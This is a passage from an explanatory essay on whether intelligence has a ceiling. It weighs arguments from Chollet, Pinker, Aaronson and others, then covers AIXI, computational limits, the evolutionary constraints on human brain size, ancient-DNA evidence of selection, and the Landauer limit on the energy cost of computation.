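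Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program sees two coin tosses and must predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of three tosses, and any fixed rule for predicting the third gets exactly four of them right. One rule can beat another only if some sequences are more likely than others. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system with limited energy will do better by specialising than by trying to master everything.

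The theorem doesn't imply that human intelligence is near a maximum, because the real world is full of regularities that some minds can exploit better than others. Goldfeder and colleagues don't suggest otherwise. They want engineers to aim for AI that learns to surpass people at every important thing people do, and that also does useful things people can't. If human intelligence is narrow, as LeCun believes, that is a reason to expect that greater intelligence is possible.

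### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet also emphasises specialisation, but he is more doubtful about what extra brainpower could achieve. In his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that a mind is intelligent only in relation to particular problems and surroundings. He imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, where it might not survive more than a few days. In his view, a human brain works well because it suits a human body and upbringing.

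He thinks most of what people can do comes from outside their heads, from language, tools and the knowledge earlier generations left behind. A better brain would add little unless those improved too. He points to science, where resources have grown exponentially while the rate of progress, in his judgement, has stayed roughly constant.

This is a good reason to doubt that one very intelligent machine could transform the world overnight, but a weaker reason to think that no mind could be much smarter than a person. Chess programs beat every human even though both players face the same board and follow the same rules, so brainpower can still decide the outcome. A machine can also learn in surroundings of its own, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games against itself without waiting for human opponents.

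Programmers can simulate Go because they know all its rules, but they can't yet simulate a sick patient well enough to replace a clinical trial. Chollet's argument is therefore strongest in fields like medicine. Another explanation for his evidence from science is that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. If so, the remaining ones need more thought, and a more intelligent researcher would be more valuable than before. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Chollet as calling human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense, and he doesn't present it as the highest possible.

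### A quantity or a collection of mechanisms

Steven Pinker of Harvard made his case in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball move that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, so he concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects engineers to keep building better gadgets for particular jobs, but not a superintelligence.

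In his dialogue with Pinker, Deutsch gave an economic reason to expect general machines. Washing machines used to contain custom circuits that could only run a washing machine. Manufacturers switched to general-purpose chips because programming one had become cheaper than designing a new circuit. Pinker replied that nobody would use a washing machine's chip to play a modern video game. So far, AI has developed more as Deutsch's argument suggests. In 2022 Pinker observed that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, and people now use its successors for both, as well as for programming.

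Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, but he thought he could describe something almost anyone would recognise as superintelligent. He imagined a program that simulates Albert Einstein's brain at a thousand times its original speed. Each year of Einstein's work would take it about nine hours. Starting from the physics of 1904, it would reach special relativity within a day and general relativity, which took Einstein another ten years, by about the fourth day. Aaronson then added equally fast versions of other great minds, working with thousands of copies of themselves, and asked whether they wouldn't quickly become the leading intellectual force on Earth.

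Pinker pointed out that there were many subjects in which Einstein was not brilliant. In the early 1950s, Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker argued that a faster Einstein would merely have reached that opinion sooner. Pinker also argued that searching for scientific theories a thousand times faster would hardly help, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity and what matters is looking in the right place. Aaronson answered that a sped-up simulation of Einstein would have both his talent for looking in the right place and the extra speed.

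The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought speed was the wrong thing to consider. In a comment in *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022), he imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution. The likely result would be thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough. Speed multiplies what a mind can already do, so Aaronson's example depends on starting with someone exceptional.

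Starting with Einstein may not be enough either. He spent decades looking for a unified theory of physics and made no useful progress. *Einstein-Years* (2022), by a theoretical physicist, attributes this to his background and interests rather than his age. They suited him to certain problems, but his interests eventually led him nowhere, and another thousand years might not have helped. The paper suggests simulating a whole population of scientists instead, with new geniuses appearing as the problems change. A community of physicists produced the Standard Model, the current theory of fundamental particles, which Einstein would not have produced in a hundred years of work.

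This version of the thought experiment still supports Aaronson's conclusion, and it requires only many human-level minds running fast. It remains open to another of Pinker's objections, that scientists have to wait for experiments however quickly they think.

Psychologists do have a candidate for a single quantity behind intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, *g*, is the statistical summary of that tendency. If each pair of scores on ten tests has a correlation of 0.3, the best single summary accounts for

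$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.3}{10} = 37\%$$

of the variation in scores. In a second exchange, which Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he passed on a question from his friend Sarah Constantin. Pinker accepts that *g* is real and that it correlates with physical features such as the thickness of the cortex. So why wouldn't it still mean something well above the highest human level?

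Pinker replied that *g* only describes differences among people. He compared it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Better swimmers may also tend to be better fencers, but that doesn't explain how bodies work or show that a superathlete is possible. Since the 1970s, simple programs have been able to beat people at some parts of IQ tests, such as remembering strings of digits, while doing little else. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor doesn't need a single cause. If every test draws on a random sample of many small, independent abilities, any two tests will share some, so their scores will correlate.

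Pinker's own account leaves room for smarter minds, though. He suggests that *g* probably reflects the overall efficiency of the brain, including the speed of its signals and the amount of neural tissue. A machine can have faster signals and more computing hardware. Nobody knows how much extra ability would result, but the idea of extending the scale beyond humans isn't meaningless.

He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but no single body could have. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have mocked the idea of one device that plays music, keeps a calendar, does calculations and lets people talk to their friends. The sceptic would have been right that each of these was very hard, but one machine now does them all.

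### The highest possible score

Arle claims both that intelligence has an upper limit and that current AI is close to it. The existence of a limit is easy to accept, since some measures have one by definition, such as an exam on which nobody can score more than 100 per cent. But if a series of AI systems scored 60, 90 and 99 per cent, that would show only that the exam had become too easy. To show that AI is near a limit on intelligence itself, Arle would need evidence that gains are shrinking on tasks where there is still much room to improve. Even that might reveal only a limit of one method of building AI, and another method might go further.

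The measure that Legg and Hutter proposed has a known maximum, which belongs to Hutter's ideal agent AIXI. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world. It gives each environment μ its weight from Legg and Hutter's formula, adjusted for how well the environment predicted *h*, the history of everything the agent has seen:

$$w(\mu \mid h) \propto 2^{-K(\mu)} \times \mu(h)$$

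Here μ(*h*) is the probability that the environment would have produced that history. Suppose the program for a coin that always lands heads is five bits longer than the program for a fair coin. AIXI starts by treating the fair coin as 32 times as likely. Each head halves the fair coin's relative weight, so the two are equally likely after five heads in a row. After ten, the coin that always lands heads is 32 times as likely.

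AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the environments according to their weights. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because trying something unfamiliar is the best choice whenever the knowledge it is likely to yield would raise later rewards enough to outweigh any immediate loss.

A short proof limits how many mistakes a learner of this kind can make. Suppose a fixed rule produces a sequence of ones and zeros, and the learner always predicts the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, so at most 2^−*m* is left after *m* mistakes. The true rule keeps its weight of 2^−*K*, where *K* is the length of its program in bits, so the learner can make at most *K* mistakes. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the learner will make at most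 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program, and no procedure can always tell whether a program will finish. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues warn that the simplest ones would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in intelligence. AIXI also can't treat itself as part of the world it is studying, because it only considers computable environments and is not itself computable.

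Nothing about AIXI suggests that humans are near the maximum. The speed of light is an upper limit for runners too, but it doesn't show that the fastest runner is nearly as fast as anything could be. Genewein and colleagues place human-level AI, ASI and AIXI along one continuum, with AIXI at the end. But AIXI doesn't prove that anyone can build machines far above people either. The amount of computation needed could stop practical machines a long way below AIXI, and we can't tell from AIXI whether they would stop just above the human level or far beyond it.

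### Limits on every mind

Some problems would be hard for any mind. Genewein and colleagues list several reasons, including the laws of physics, the time that experiments take, the limits of measurement, and results in logic such as Gödel's theorem.

Many puzzles and planning problems become exponentially harder as they grow. Suppose a problem consists of *n* yes-or-no choices, and a computer can solve it only by trying all 2^*n* combinations. A computer that can try 2^60 combinations, about 10^18, can handle 60 choices. With a million times as much computing power, it can handle

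$$60 + \log_2(10^6) \approx 80$$

choices. A millionfold increase in computing power adds only 20 choices, and the thousandfold increase in Aaronson's example adds only 10.

This calculation assumes that the computer has no shortcut, but it often has one. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of places. Trying every route is impractical for even a few dozen places. Yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points, and proved that it was the shortest, using a program that ruled out enormous numbers of routes without examining them. Nobody has proved that problems of this kind must always take exponential time. Genewein and colleagues note that many such limits apply to the worst cases, and that approximate solutions often work well in practice.

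Shortcuts are less help with chaotic systems such as the weather, where small errors grow. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a million times as accurate would extend the forecast by about 40 days, or 20 doublings. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow faster, so the gain would be smaller. A superintelligent forecaster would probably be no better than a human one at predicting whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

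Experiments also take time, and Pinker and Deutsch both think this makes runaway growth in machine intelligence unlikely. Researchers running a clinical trial, for example, have to wait for patients to get better or worse. By the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, if waiting for results takes up 20 per cent of a project, a machine that did all the thinking instantly would finish only five times as fast. It could shorten the wait by choosing more informative experiments or running many at once, but it couldn't eliminate it.

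These limits apply to people as well as machines. On a problem close to one of them, such as forecasting next year's weather, a much more capable mind would have little advantage over a person. On other problems, such as chess, people turned out to be far below what was possible, and nobody could have worked out the size of that gap from a list of fundamental limits. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that we can't tell from the known limits whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the climate of the past.

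### The intelligence of groups

An article in The Conversation (February 2026) argues against comparing AI with individual people. Scientists depend on shared language, methods and institutions, and studies find that a group can outperform its most capable member if its members have different perspectives and communicate and coordinate well. On this view, a machine that beats one person at an exam hasn't surpassed human intelligence, because human intelligence belongs mostly to groups.

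History offers some support for this view. Deutsch (2019) argues that if early humans had used thinking mainly to innovate, rapid progress would have begun as soon as people could think. He infers that for most of prehistory people used it to imitate one another, which would help to explain the long delay before farming. On his account, they lacked what he calls traditions of criticism, customs that let people question accepted ideas without destroying their society. He thinks the Enlightenment made these traditions the basis of modern civilisation.

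This raises the standard a machine has to meet, from one person to a research field or a whole society. But it also counts against the idea that no mind could be much smarter than a human, since organisations already do more than any member could alone. The question then is whether machines can form capable groups too.

The Conversation's article claims that AI systems can't be much smarter than humans because they process information in isolation and don't cooperate. That description is out of date, since Genewein and colleagues cite a system in which many AI agents propose hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs and compete in tournaments to select the best. The article's point about diversity is stronger. About 80 per cent of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so models learn from a narrow part of human experience.

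A million copies of one model can work very fast, but they tend to make the same mistakes, whereas groups of people do well partly because their members make different ones. Engineers could train the copies on different material so that they disagree more usefully, but averaging their weights to share what they have learned becomes harder as the copies diverge.

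## What limited the evolution of the human brain

Three million years ago, human ancestors had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, a little larger than a chimpanzee's. By 300,000 years ago the average had roughly tripled, and it has not grown since. Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, had brains at least as large as those of people today. Some anthropologists think human brains have shrunk slightly since the last ice age, though others dispute this.

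The human brain may have stopped getting larger because a larger one would not have been more intelligent. In that case, human intelligence may be near the most that nerve cells can produce. Or the brain may have stopped growing because a larger one would have needed too much food, made birth too dangerous or taken too long to mature. Those limits come from human bodies and ways of life, and people have since changed both.

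### Neuron counts across species

Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. A cow's brain weighs more than 100 times as much as a mouse's, but cows are not obviously cleverer. A bigger body has more skin to monitor and more muscle to control, so biologists compare an animal's brain with the size they would expect for its body. The human brain is 7.5 times as large as expected, the bottlenose dolphin's is 5.3 times as large, and an ox's is half as large, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*.

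The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted the cells in brains by dissolving the tissue into a uniform liquid, in which the cells' nuclei floated, and counting the nuclei in small samples. By 2014 she and her colleagues had surveyed 41 species of mammal. In rodents, a brain with twice the mass has only 60 per cent more neurons, because the neurons grow larger and spread out. Primate neurons mostly stay small, so an owl monkey, with about twice the brain mass of a marmoset, has about twice as many neurons. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, would weigh 45 kilograms instead of 1.4.

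Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. If so, human ancestors became more intelligent largely because their ordinary primate brains grew larger, and the neuron counts provide no evidence that this growth had stopped increasing intelligence.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
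| Great apes | 20 to 40 billion | About 6 to 9 billion |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 16 to 20 billion |
| Elephant | About 250 billion | About 6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | Unknown | About 37 billion |

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell uses the figures for elephants and whales to argue that three groups of mammals separately evolved large brains of a similar scale. If animals with such different bodies had all levelled off at the same point, mammal brains might have a common ceiling, but the neuron counts don't show this. The pilot whale has about six times as many cortical neurons as the elephant and twice as many as a person. All three have far more than a mouse, which has about 14 million, but the largest brains from any three groups of big, long-lived animals would have high counts. Living animals also can't show whether their ancestors' brains had stopped growing, which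 would take a series of fossils for each group.

The whale figure is also uncertain. Researchers estimated it by counting cells in thin slices of whale cortex and scaling up. Herculano-Houzel had predicted only a few billion cortical neurons, based on the brains of whales' hoofed relatives. If she is right, humans may have more cortical neurons than any other animal. But if the higher count is right, mammals can have far more cortical neurons than humans do, and the number of neurons doesn't by itself determine how intelligent an animal is.

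Speed may explain part of the difference. The neurobiologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke found that the number of cortical neurons and the speed of their activity together best predicted intelligence across species. An elephant's neurons are about six times as large as a person's, so they sit further apart and signals take longer to pass between them. About 97 per cent of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

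### Food

Herculano-Houzel thinks the supply of food limited the size of great apes' brains. Their brains use about 9 per cent of their calories, and they have to spend up to eight hours a day finding food, so an ape can't easily feed both a very large body and a very large brain. She argues that human ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food easier to digest, and that their brains then grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons in *Homo habilis* to 60 billion in *Homo erectus* and 86 billion today.

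The weak point of the cooking hypothesis is its timing. Scientific American puts the first use of fire at about 1.5 million years ago, but archaeologists dispute the oldest traces. Clear evidence of regular fires dates from only about 400,000 years ago, after most of the brain's growth had happened. Eating more meat or pounding food with stones could have supplied the extra energy earlier.

Another theory is that evolving smaller guts freed the energy human ancestors needed for larger brains. In 2011 Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 species of mammal and found that those with larger brains did not generally have smaller guts. Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported in 2016 that people use about 400 more kilocalories a day than chimpanzees, after adjusting for body size. Human ancestors therefore seem to have increased their total energy use, which suggests that the limit food placed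 on brain size was not fixed.

By a simple estimate, a further increase in brain size would need little energy. At 20 watts, the brain uses about 410 kilocalories a day, or nearly 5 for every billion neurons. Ten billion more neurons would need about 50 kilocalories a day, roughly half a banana. That is trivial for someone with plenty of food, but for a hunter-gatherer who often went hungry it was a real burden, though not obviously an impossible one.

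### Birth and childhood

In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed what became known as the obstetrical dilemma. He argued that upright walking favoured narrow hips, while large-brained babies needed a wide birth canal. In his view, women's hips therefore evolved to a compromise, and mothers gave birth early, before the baby's head became too large. A newborn human's brain is only about 30 per cent of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent in chimpanzees.

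Researchers have challenged several parts of this explanation. Anna Warrener and colleagues found in 2015 that people with wider hips did not use more energy to walk or run. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's energy supply, more than the width of her hips, determines when pregnancy ends. By the last months her metabolism runs at about twice its resting rate, which is close to the most that people can sustain for so long. Human pregnancy is also slightly longer than expected for a primate of human size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that babies are born early. In 2024 Nicole Webb and colleagues reported that chimpanzee babies also fit tightly through the birth canal, so the difficulty may be older than upright walking.

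Hip width may still matter because of its effect on the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle that supports the organs above it. Ekaterina Stansfield and colleagues modelled the pelvic floor and found in 2021 that it sags disproportionately as it gets wider. A woman with a much wider birth canal might walk efficiently but have a higher risk of injury. Mothers and babies still die in obstructed labour where surgery is not available, so large heads have put both at risk, whatever determined the width of the canal.

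Birth can limit only the size of the brain at birth, however. More than two-thirds of the brain's growth happens afterwards, so a larger adult brain could evolve if it kept growing for longer. This would require more energy during childhood. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain's energy use peaks at around the age of five, when the brain uses more than 40 per cent of the child's energy. Children's bodies grow most slowly at about the same age, which suggests that the brain's energy use slows body growth.

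A longer childhood also leaves more time to die before having children. If one young person in a hundred died each year in a group of hunter-gatherers, five more years of growing up would mean that about 5 per cent of the children who would otherwise have become parents died first. A larger brain would have had to improve reproduction by more than enough to offset those deaths in order to spread. But children also use those years to learn, and adults can feed and protect them, so the benefits of a longer childhood might have made up for the extra deaths.

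These limits on food, birth and childhood have little to do with how well a larger brain would think. A child in a rich country today has plenty to eat, could have been born by caesarean section, and will almost certainly survive to adulthood.

### Wiring, delay and heat

Limits inside the brain would be more serious, since better food and medicine could not remove them. In species with larger brains, the long fibres that connect distant regions take up a larger share of the space, leaving less for cell bodies and synapses. Signals also have further to travel.

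Thicker axons carry signals faster, but Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent. A brain with twice the volume is about 1.26 times as far across. To keep the same delay between its two sides, signals would have to travel 1.26 times as fast, which would take axons about 1.6 times as wide. Each long axon would then use

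$$1.26 \times 1.6 \approx 2$$

times as much energy and take up about three times as much space. Fibres insulated with myelin do better, because their speed rises roughly in proportion to their width.

Large brains partly avoid the problem by dividing into regions that do much of their work locally. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that these divisions are a way of coping with size, not a sign of greater intelligence. Fewer direct connections may also make a brain less capable. In a 2009 study of 29 people, Edward Bullmore and colleagues found that those whose brain regions communicated most directly and quickly had the best working memory. Packing more neurons into the same space would not solve this either, because the neurons would have to shrink, and thinner axons fire more false signals. The thinnest axons probably already fire about six a second, and slightly thinner ones would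 fire more than 100.

These findings suggest that returns diminish as brains grow, but they don't show that human brains had reached the size at which returns stop. Healthy adults' brains range from about 1,000 to almost 2,000 cubic centimetres. People with larger brains do slightly better on mental tests on average, whereas they should do worse if delay seriously impaired larger brains. Michael McDaniel combined earlier studies in 2005 and found a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and test scores, and Gideon Nave and colleagues found 0.19 in a 2019 study of more than 13,000 people. Even the higher figure means that brain size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores.

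Heat is a less convincing limit. Cannell divides 10 watts by a surface area of 0.01 square metres and gets 1,000 watts per square metre, about the intensity of strong sunlight. He infers that large brains depend on humans' unusual ability to cool themselves by sweating. But a sphere with the volume of a human brain has a surface area of about 0.06 square metres, so even 20 watts would be only about 340 watts per square metre.

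Most of the brain's heat leaves in the blood. About three-quarters of a litre flows through the brain each minute, and warming the amount that passes each second by one degree takes about 47 joules. The brain's 20 watts therefore warm the blood by about 0.4 degrees. A larger brain would receive more blood, so the blood need not warm by more than this. The danger of overheating when people run in hot weather comes mainly from the heat their muscles produce.

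### The evolutionary optimality challenge

If food and childbirth were the main limits, people might now be able to improve on the brain that evolved. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (2008) proposed a test for such ideas, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. They ask why, if a change would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version, gives three kinds of answer.

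The tradeoffs that shaped the human brain have changed, so a trait that was harmful on the African savannah may be useful now. Extra brain growth in the womb or in infancy would have used scarce food and made birth more dangerous, but many parents now have enough food and medical care to support it. Similarly, a hunter-gatherer who concentrated on one thing for hours might not have noticed a predator, but that kind of concentration is useful in office work.

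Evolution may also have been unable to produce some traits that would have made humans more intelligent. No animal could grow a silicon chip to help it calculate. Natural selection can get stuck at a local optimum, or there may have been too little time. If a mutation raises the number of surviving children by 0.1 per cent, it takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 copies of a gene to half of them. At 29 years a generation, that is about 267,000 years, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

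Bostrom and colleagues mention two genes involved in brain development, variants of which seemed to have spread quickly in the last 37,000 years. These variants appeared to be useful ones that had not yet reached everyone. Later studies found no link between them and IQ or brain size, so they are no longer a good example of this.

The remaining answer is that people value traits that natural selection does not favor. Someone might want a much better long-term memory, or a gift for mathematics, even if it meant having fewer children. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that such a trait probably failed to spread because of some drawback, which might be unpleasant. Scientists who engineered mice with better memories found that the mice were also more sensitive to pain.

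If no answer to the challenge fits, that is a reason for caution. For example, drugs such as modafinil let people sleep less. This may do harm even if people no longer need sleep to save energy, because sleep has other functions that scientists only partly understand. The method's weakness is that people can usually think of a plausible evolutionary story for any trait. The method can help researchers choose which changes to test, but it can't measure how far the human brain is from its best possible form.

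### Algernon's law

Yudkowsky (1996) had made a similar point more bluntly in *Algernon's Law*: "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named the law after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence does not last. He reasoned that if a simple mutation could make people much cleverer without any drawback, it would already have spread.

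The argument depends mostly on the words "simple" and "major", as some arithmetic shows. A particular single-letter change in DNA arises in roughly one of every 80 million copies passed on to children. In an ancestral population of 10,000 people, it would appear about once in 4,000 generations, or about 17 times in two million years. Most new mutations disappear by chance even when they are useful. One that gives its carriers 1 per cent more children has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading each time it appears, so its chance of spreading at least once in 17 appearances is little more than one in four. For a mutation that gives its carriers 10 per cent more children, that chance is about 95 per cent.

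So a single mutation with a large benefit would probably have spread long ago, but evolution could easily have missed many with small benefits. Yudkowsky accepted that average intelligence might still be slowly rising. He also thought people could deliberately get round the law, since engineers can combine changes that would each be harmful alone. His main proposal was to give one mental ability more of the brain's resources and accept losses elsewhere, which might produce a brilliant specialist who would have fared badly in the wild.

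### How fast selection can change a trait

Animal breeders have a formula for how quickly selection changes a trait:

$$R = h^2 S$$

*R* is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. *S* is the difference between the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, and the average of their whole generation. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on. If *h*² is 0.5, *R* is half of *S*.

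Suppose that people one standard deviation above average in some mental ability had 1 per cent more surviving children, and that the same relationship held along the whole range. Then *S* would be 0.01 standard deviations. Nobody living in such a society could have noticed, since it amounts to an average of 2.02 children instead of 2. Over the roughly 400 generations since farming began, the total change would be

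$$400 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 2$$

standard deviations. The average person would then reach a level that only about one person in 44 reaches at the start. With selection a tenth as strong, 0.001 standard deviations a generation, the total would be only 0.2, or 3 points on an IQ scale.

This calculation assumes constant heritability and selection, which are rare over such a long time. But it shows that the time since farming began was long enough for a large change if selection was steady, and far too short if selection was weak or kept changing direction.

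Weak selection may also explain why brains stopped growing. Bostrom and colleagues quote an estimate that selection on human brain weight during the ice ages was only 0.0004 per generation. If that figure is in standard deviations, a change of one standard deviation would take about 5,000 generations, or 145,000 years. That is fast enough to account for all the growth in the fossil record, but it means that people whose brains were one standard deviation larger had only about one extra child for every 2,500. A slight increase in the disadvantages of a large brain, or a slight decrease in its benefits, would have stopped the growth even if brains had not reached a limit on how well they could think.

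### What ancient DNA shows

Researchers can now look for recent selection directly by measuring how common genetic variants were in people who lived at different times. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed ancient DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They calculated polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many variants, and tested whether the average score for each trait had changed steadily over time.

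The average genetic score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, with a margin of error of about 0.12. Scores for household income and years of schooling also rose. Most of the change came before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend faded. The change was spread across so many variants that the researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of DNA, depending on the trait, before the signal disappeared.

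At 29 years a generation, the test score rose by about 0.002 standard deviations a generation. If the score accounts for 10 per cent of the differences in test results, a reasonable figure for scores of this kind, a person one standard deviation higher on the score does only about 0.32 standard deviations better on the test. The score's total rise of about three-quarters of a standard deviation would then predict a rise in ability of only about 0.23, close to the weaker case in the worked example.

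The real change could have been larger, because the score misses most of the relevant variants. If selection had acted on test-taking ability, the missing variants would have shifted too, and by the breeder's equation the total change could have exceeded one standard deviation. The real change could also have been close to zero if the variants spread because of their other effects. Akbari and colleagues found that many of the same variants also lower the risk of traits linked to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured healthier bodies.

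Population structure is the other main difficulty. If people with slightly different variants migrated into a region, the average score would change without any selection. A score can also reflect differences in ancestry or upbringing among the modern people whose data it is based on. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, warn that this can produce false signs of selection. To avoid it, they tested each score for selection without the population that had supplied its data.

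Height shows how much ancestry can distort tests for selection. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europeans to ancestry from the Eurasian steppe rather than to selection. When Akbari and colleagues tested height without correcting for ancestry, they found an enormous change over time, which disappeared once they made the correction.

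The researchers also checked the score for schooling using effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry differences are unrelated to those in ancient Europe, and found the same trend. Effects measured within families, which remove most differences in background, also showed the trend, though much more weakly. These checks make it unlikely that migration explains the whole trend. But the researchers made them mainly for schooling, for which they had the most data, and not for test performance.

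Other studies found mixed results. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* examined 3,244 ancient people from West Eurasia and also found that a score for general cognition rose over time, but the part of the score from DNA regions linked to language stayed the same. This study probably used many of the same published genomes, so it is not fully independent. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection over the past 15,000 years on variants linked to dyslexia.

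It is also unclear what the scores measure. Bronze Age villagers had no intelligence tests or schools. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks explains that a score depends on which variants tend to occur together in modern people, and that these patterns were different in the past. He adds that the method assumes constant selection, so it may miss changes in the direction of selection.

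Hawks nevertheless thinks that human evolution has sped up in the last 40,000 years. People moved into new environments and created others through farming. There are also far more people now, so selection has more new mutations to act on than it did in the small ancestral population, which missed many useful ones.

### A wall or an unfinished process

If human intelligence had reached a biological limit, more intelligent people should have disadvantages that come from the way brains work, such as more illness, and test scores should have stayed flat even when selection favoured higher ones. A similar limit in species with very different bodies would be further evidence. There are only hints of these patterns. Some genetic variants linked to autism are also linked to slightly higher test scores, which may be a trade-off of this kind, but variants linked to schizophrenia tend to go with lower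 scores. Brain volume is a better candidate for a limit. Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on it, even though its genetics overlap with those of schooling, so brains may have stopped getting larger while other changes continued.

The evolution of the human brain would seem unfinished if people differed greatly in inherited ability, the relevant scores had risen over a long period, and people with exceptional abilities lived normal lives. The first and third points are well established. About one person in 740 scores at least three standard deviations above the average on an intelligence test, and such people do not need special food or unusually large heads. The average human brain is therefore not the best that human biology allows, whatever the limits on the most gifted people may be.

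The trend faded in the last 2,000 years, which fits either explanation. Selection might have reached a point where the drawbacks of further gains outweighed the benefits, or life in larger and more settled societies might have stopped rewarding the same abilities. Selection can also reverse, as Akbari and colleagues point out. In Iceland, for example, the average score for schooling fell during the last century because people with higher scores had fewer children. That decline is unrelated to how much intelligence a brain can support.

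## How close the brain is to the physical limits of computation

The laws of physics set a minimum energy for certain steps in a computation, whether neurons or chips carry them out. Better food and medicine can relax the limits that shaped the human brain, but nothing can relax this minimum. If the brain is close to it, no machine can do the same work on much less power. If the brain is far above it, a machine might one day think as well as a person on a small fraction of a watt.

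### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

$$E_{\min} = k T \ln 2$$

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, which relates temperature to energy. *T* is the temperature in kelvin, counted from absolute zero, and ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. The body's temperature is 310 kelvin, so the limit for a brain is

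$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

Physicists often express such small energies in electronvolts. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing a potential difference of one volt, about 1.6 × 10^−19 joules, so the limit is roughly 0.02 electronvolts.

The limit can be derived from a bit stored as a particle in a box, in the left half for 0 and the right half for 1. Erasing the bit means pushing the particle into the left half wherever it was before, which reduces two possible arrangements to one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible arrangements of the box and its surroundings together can't fall, so the number for the surroundings must at least double. The surroundings gain arrangements by absorbing heat, and *kT* ln 2 is the amount that doubles the number. Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested this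 in 2012 with a microscopic bead that could sit in either of two traps. The more slowly they erased the bead's position, the closer the heat came to Landauer's figure.

The simple formula assumes that the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that the surroundings have a single temperature, as the physicist David Wolpert explained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). If a bit is 90 per cent likely to be 0, erasing it destroys only about 0.47 bits of information and can release less than half the heat given by the formula.

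### Why an operation is not an erased bit

The brain uses about 20 watts. If it carries out 10^15 operations a second, each one uses 2 × 10^−14 joules, about seven million times the Landauer limit. By this comparison, the brain looks extremely wasteful.

The comparison treats each operation as the erasure of one bit, but arithmetic erases more than that. A chip that adds 3 and 5 keeps the answer, 8, and discards the inputs, which can't be recovered from the answer because 2 and 6 also add up to 8. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit number therefore erases at least 8 bits, and the steps in between erase more. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient multipliers in current designs erase 8*n*² bits to multiply two *n*-bit numbers, which is 128 bits for 4-bit numbers and 512 for 8-bit ones. If each of the brain's operations were an 8-bit multiplication like this,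 the minimum energy per operation would be about 1.5 × 10^−18 joules, and the brain would use about 13,000 times that.

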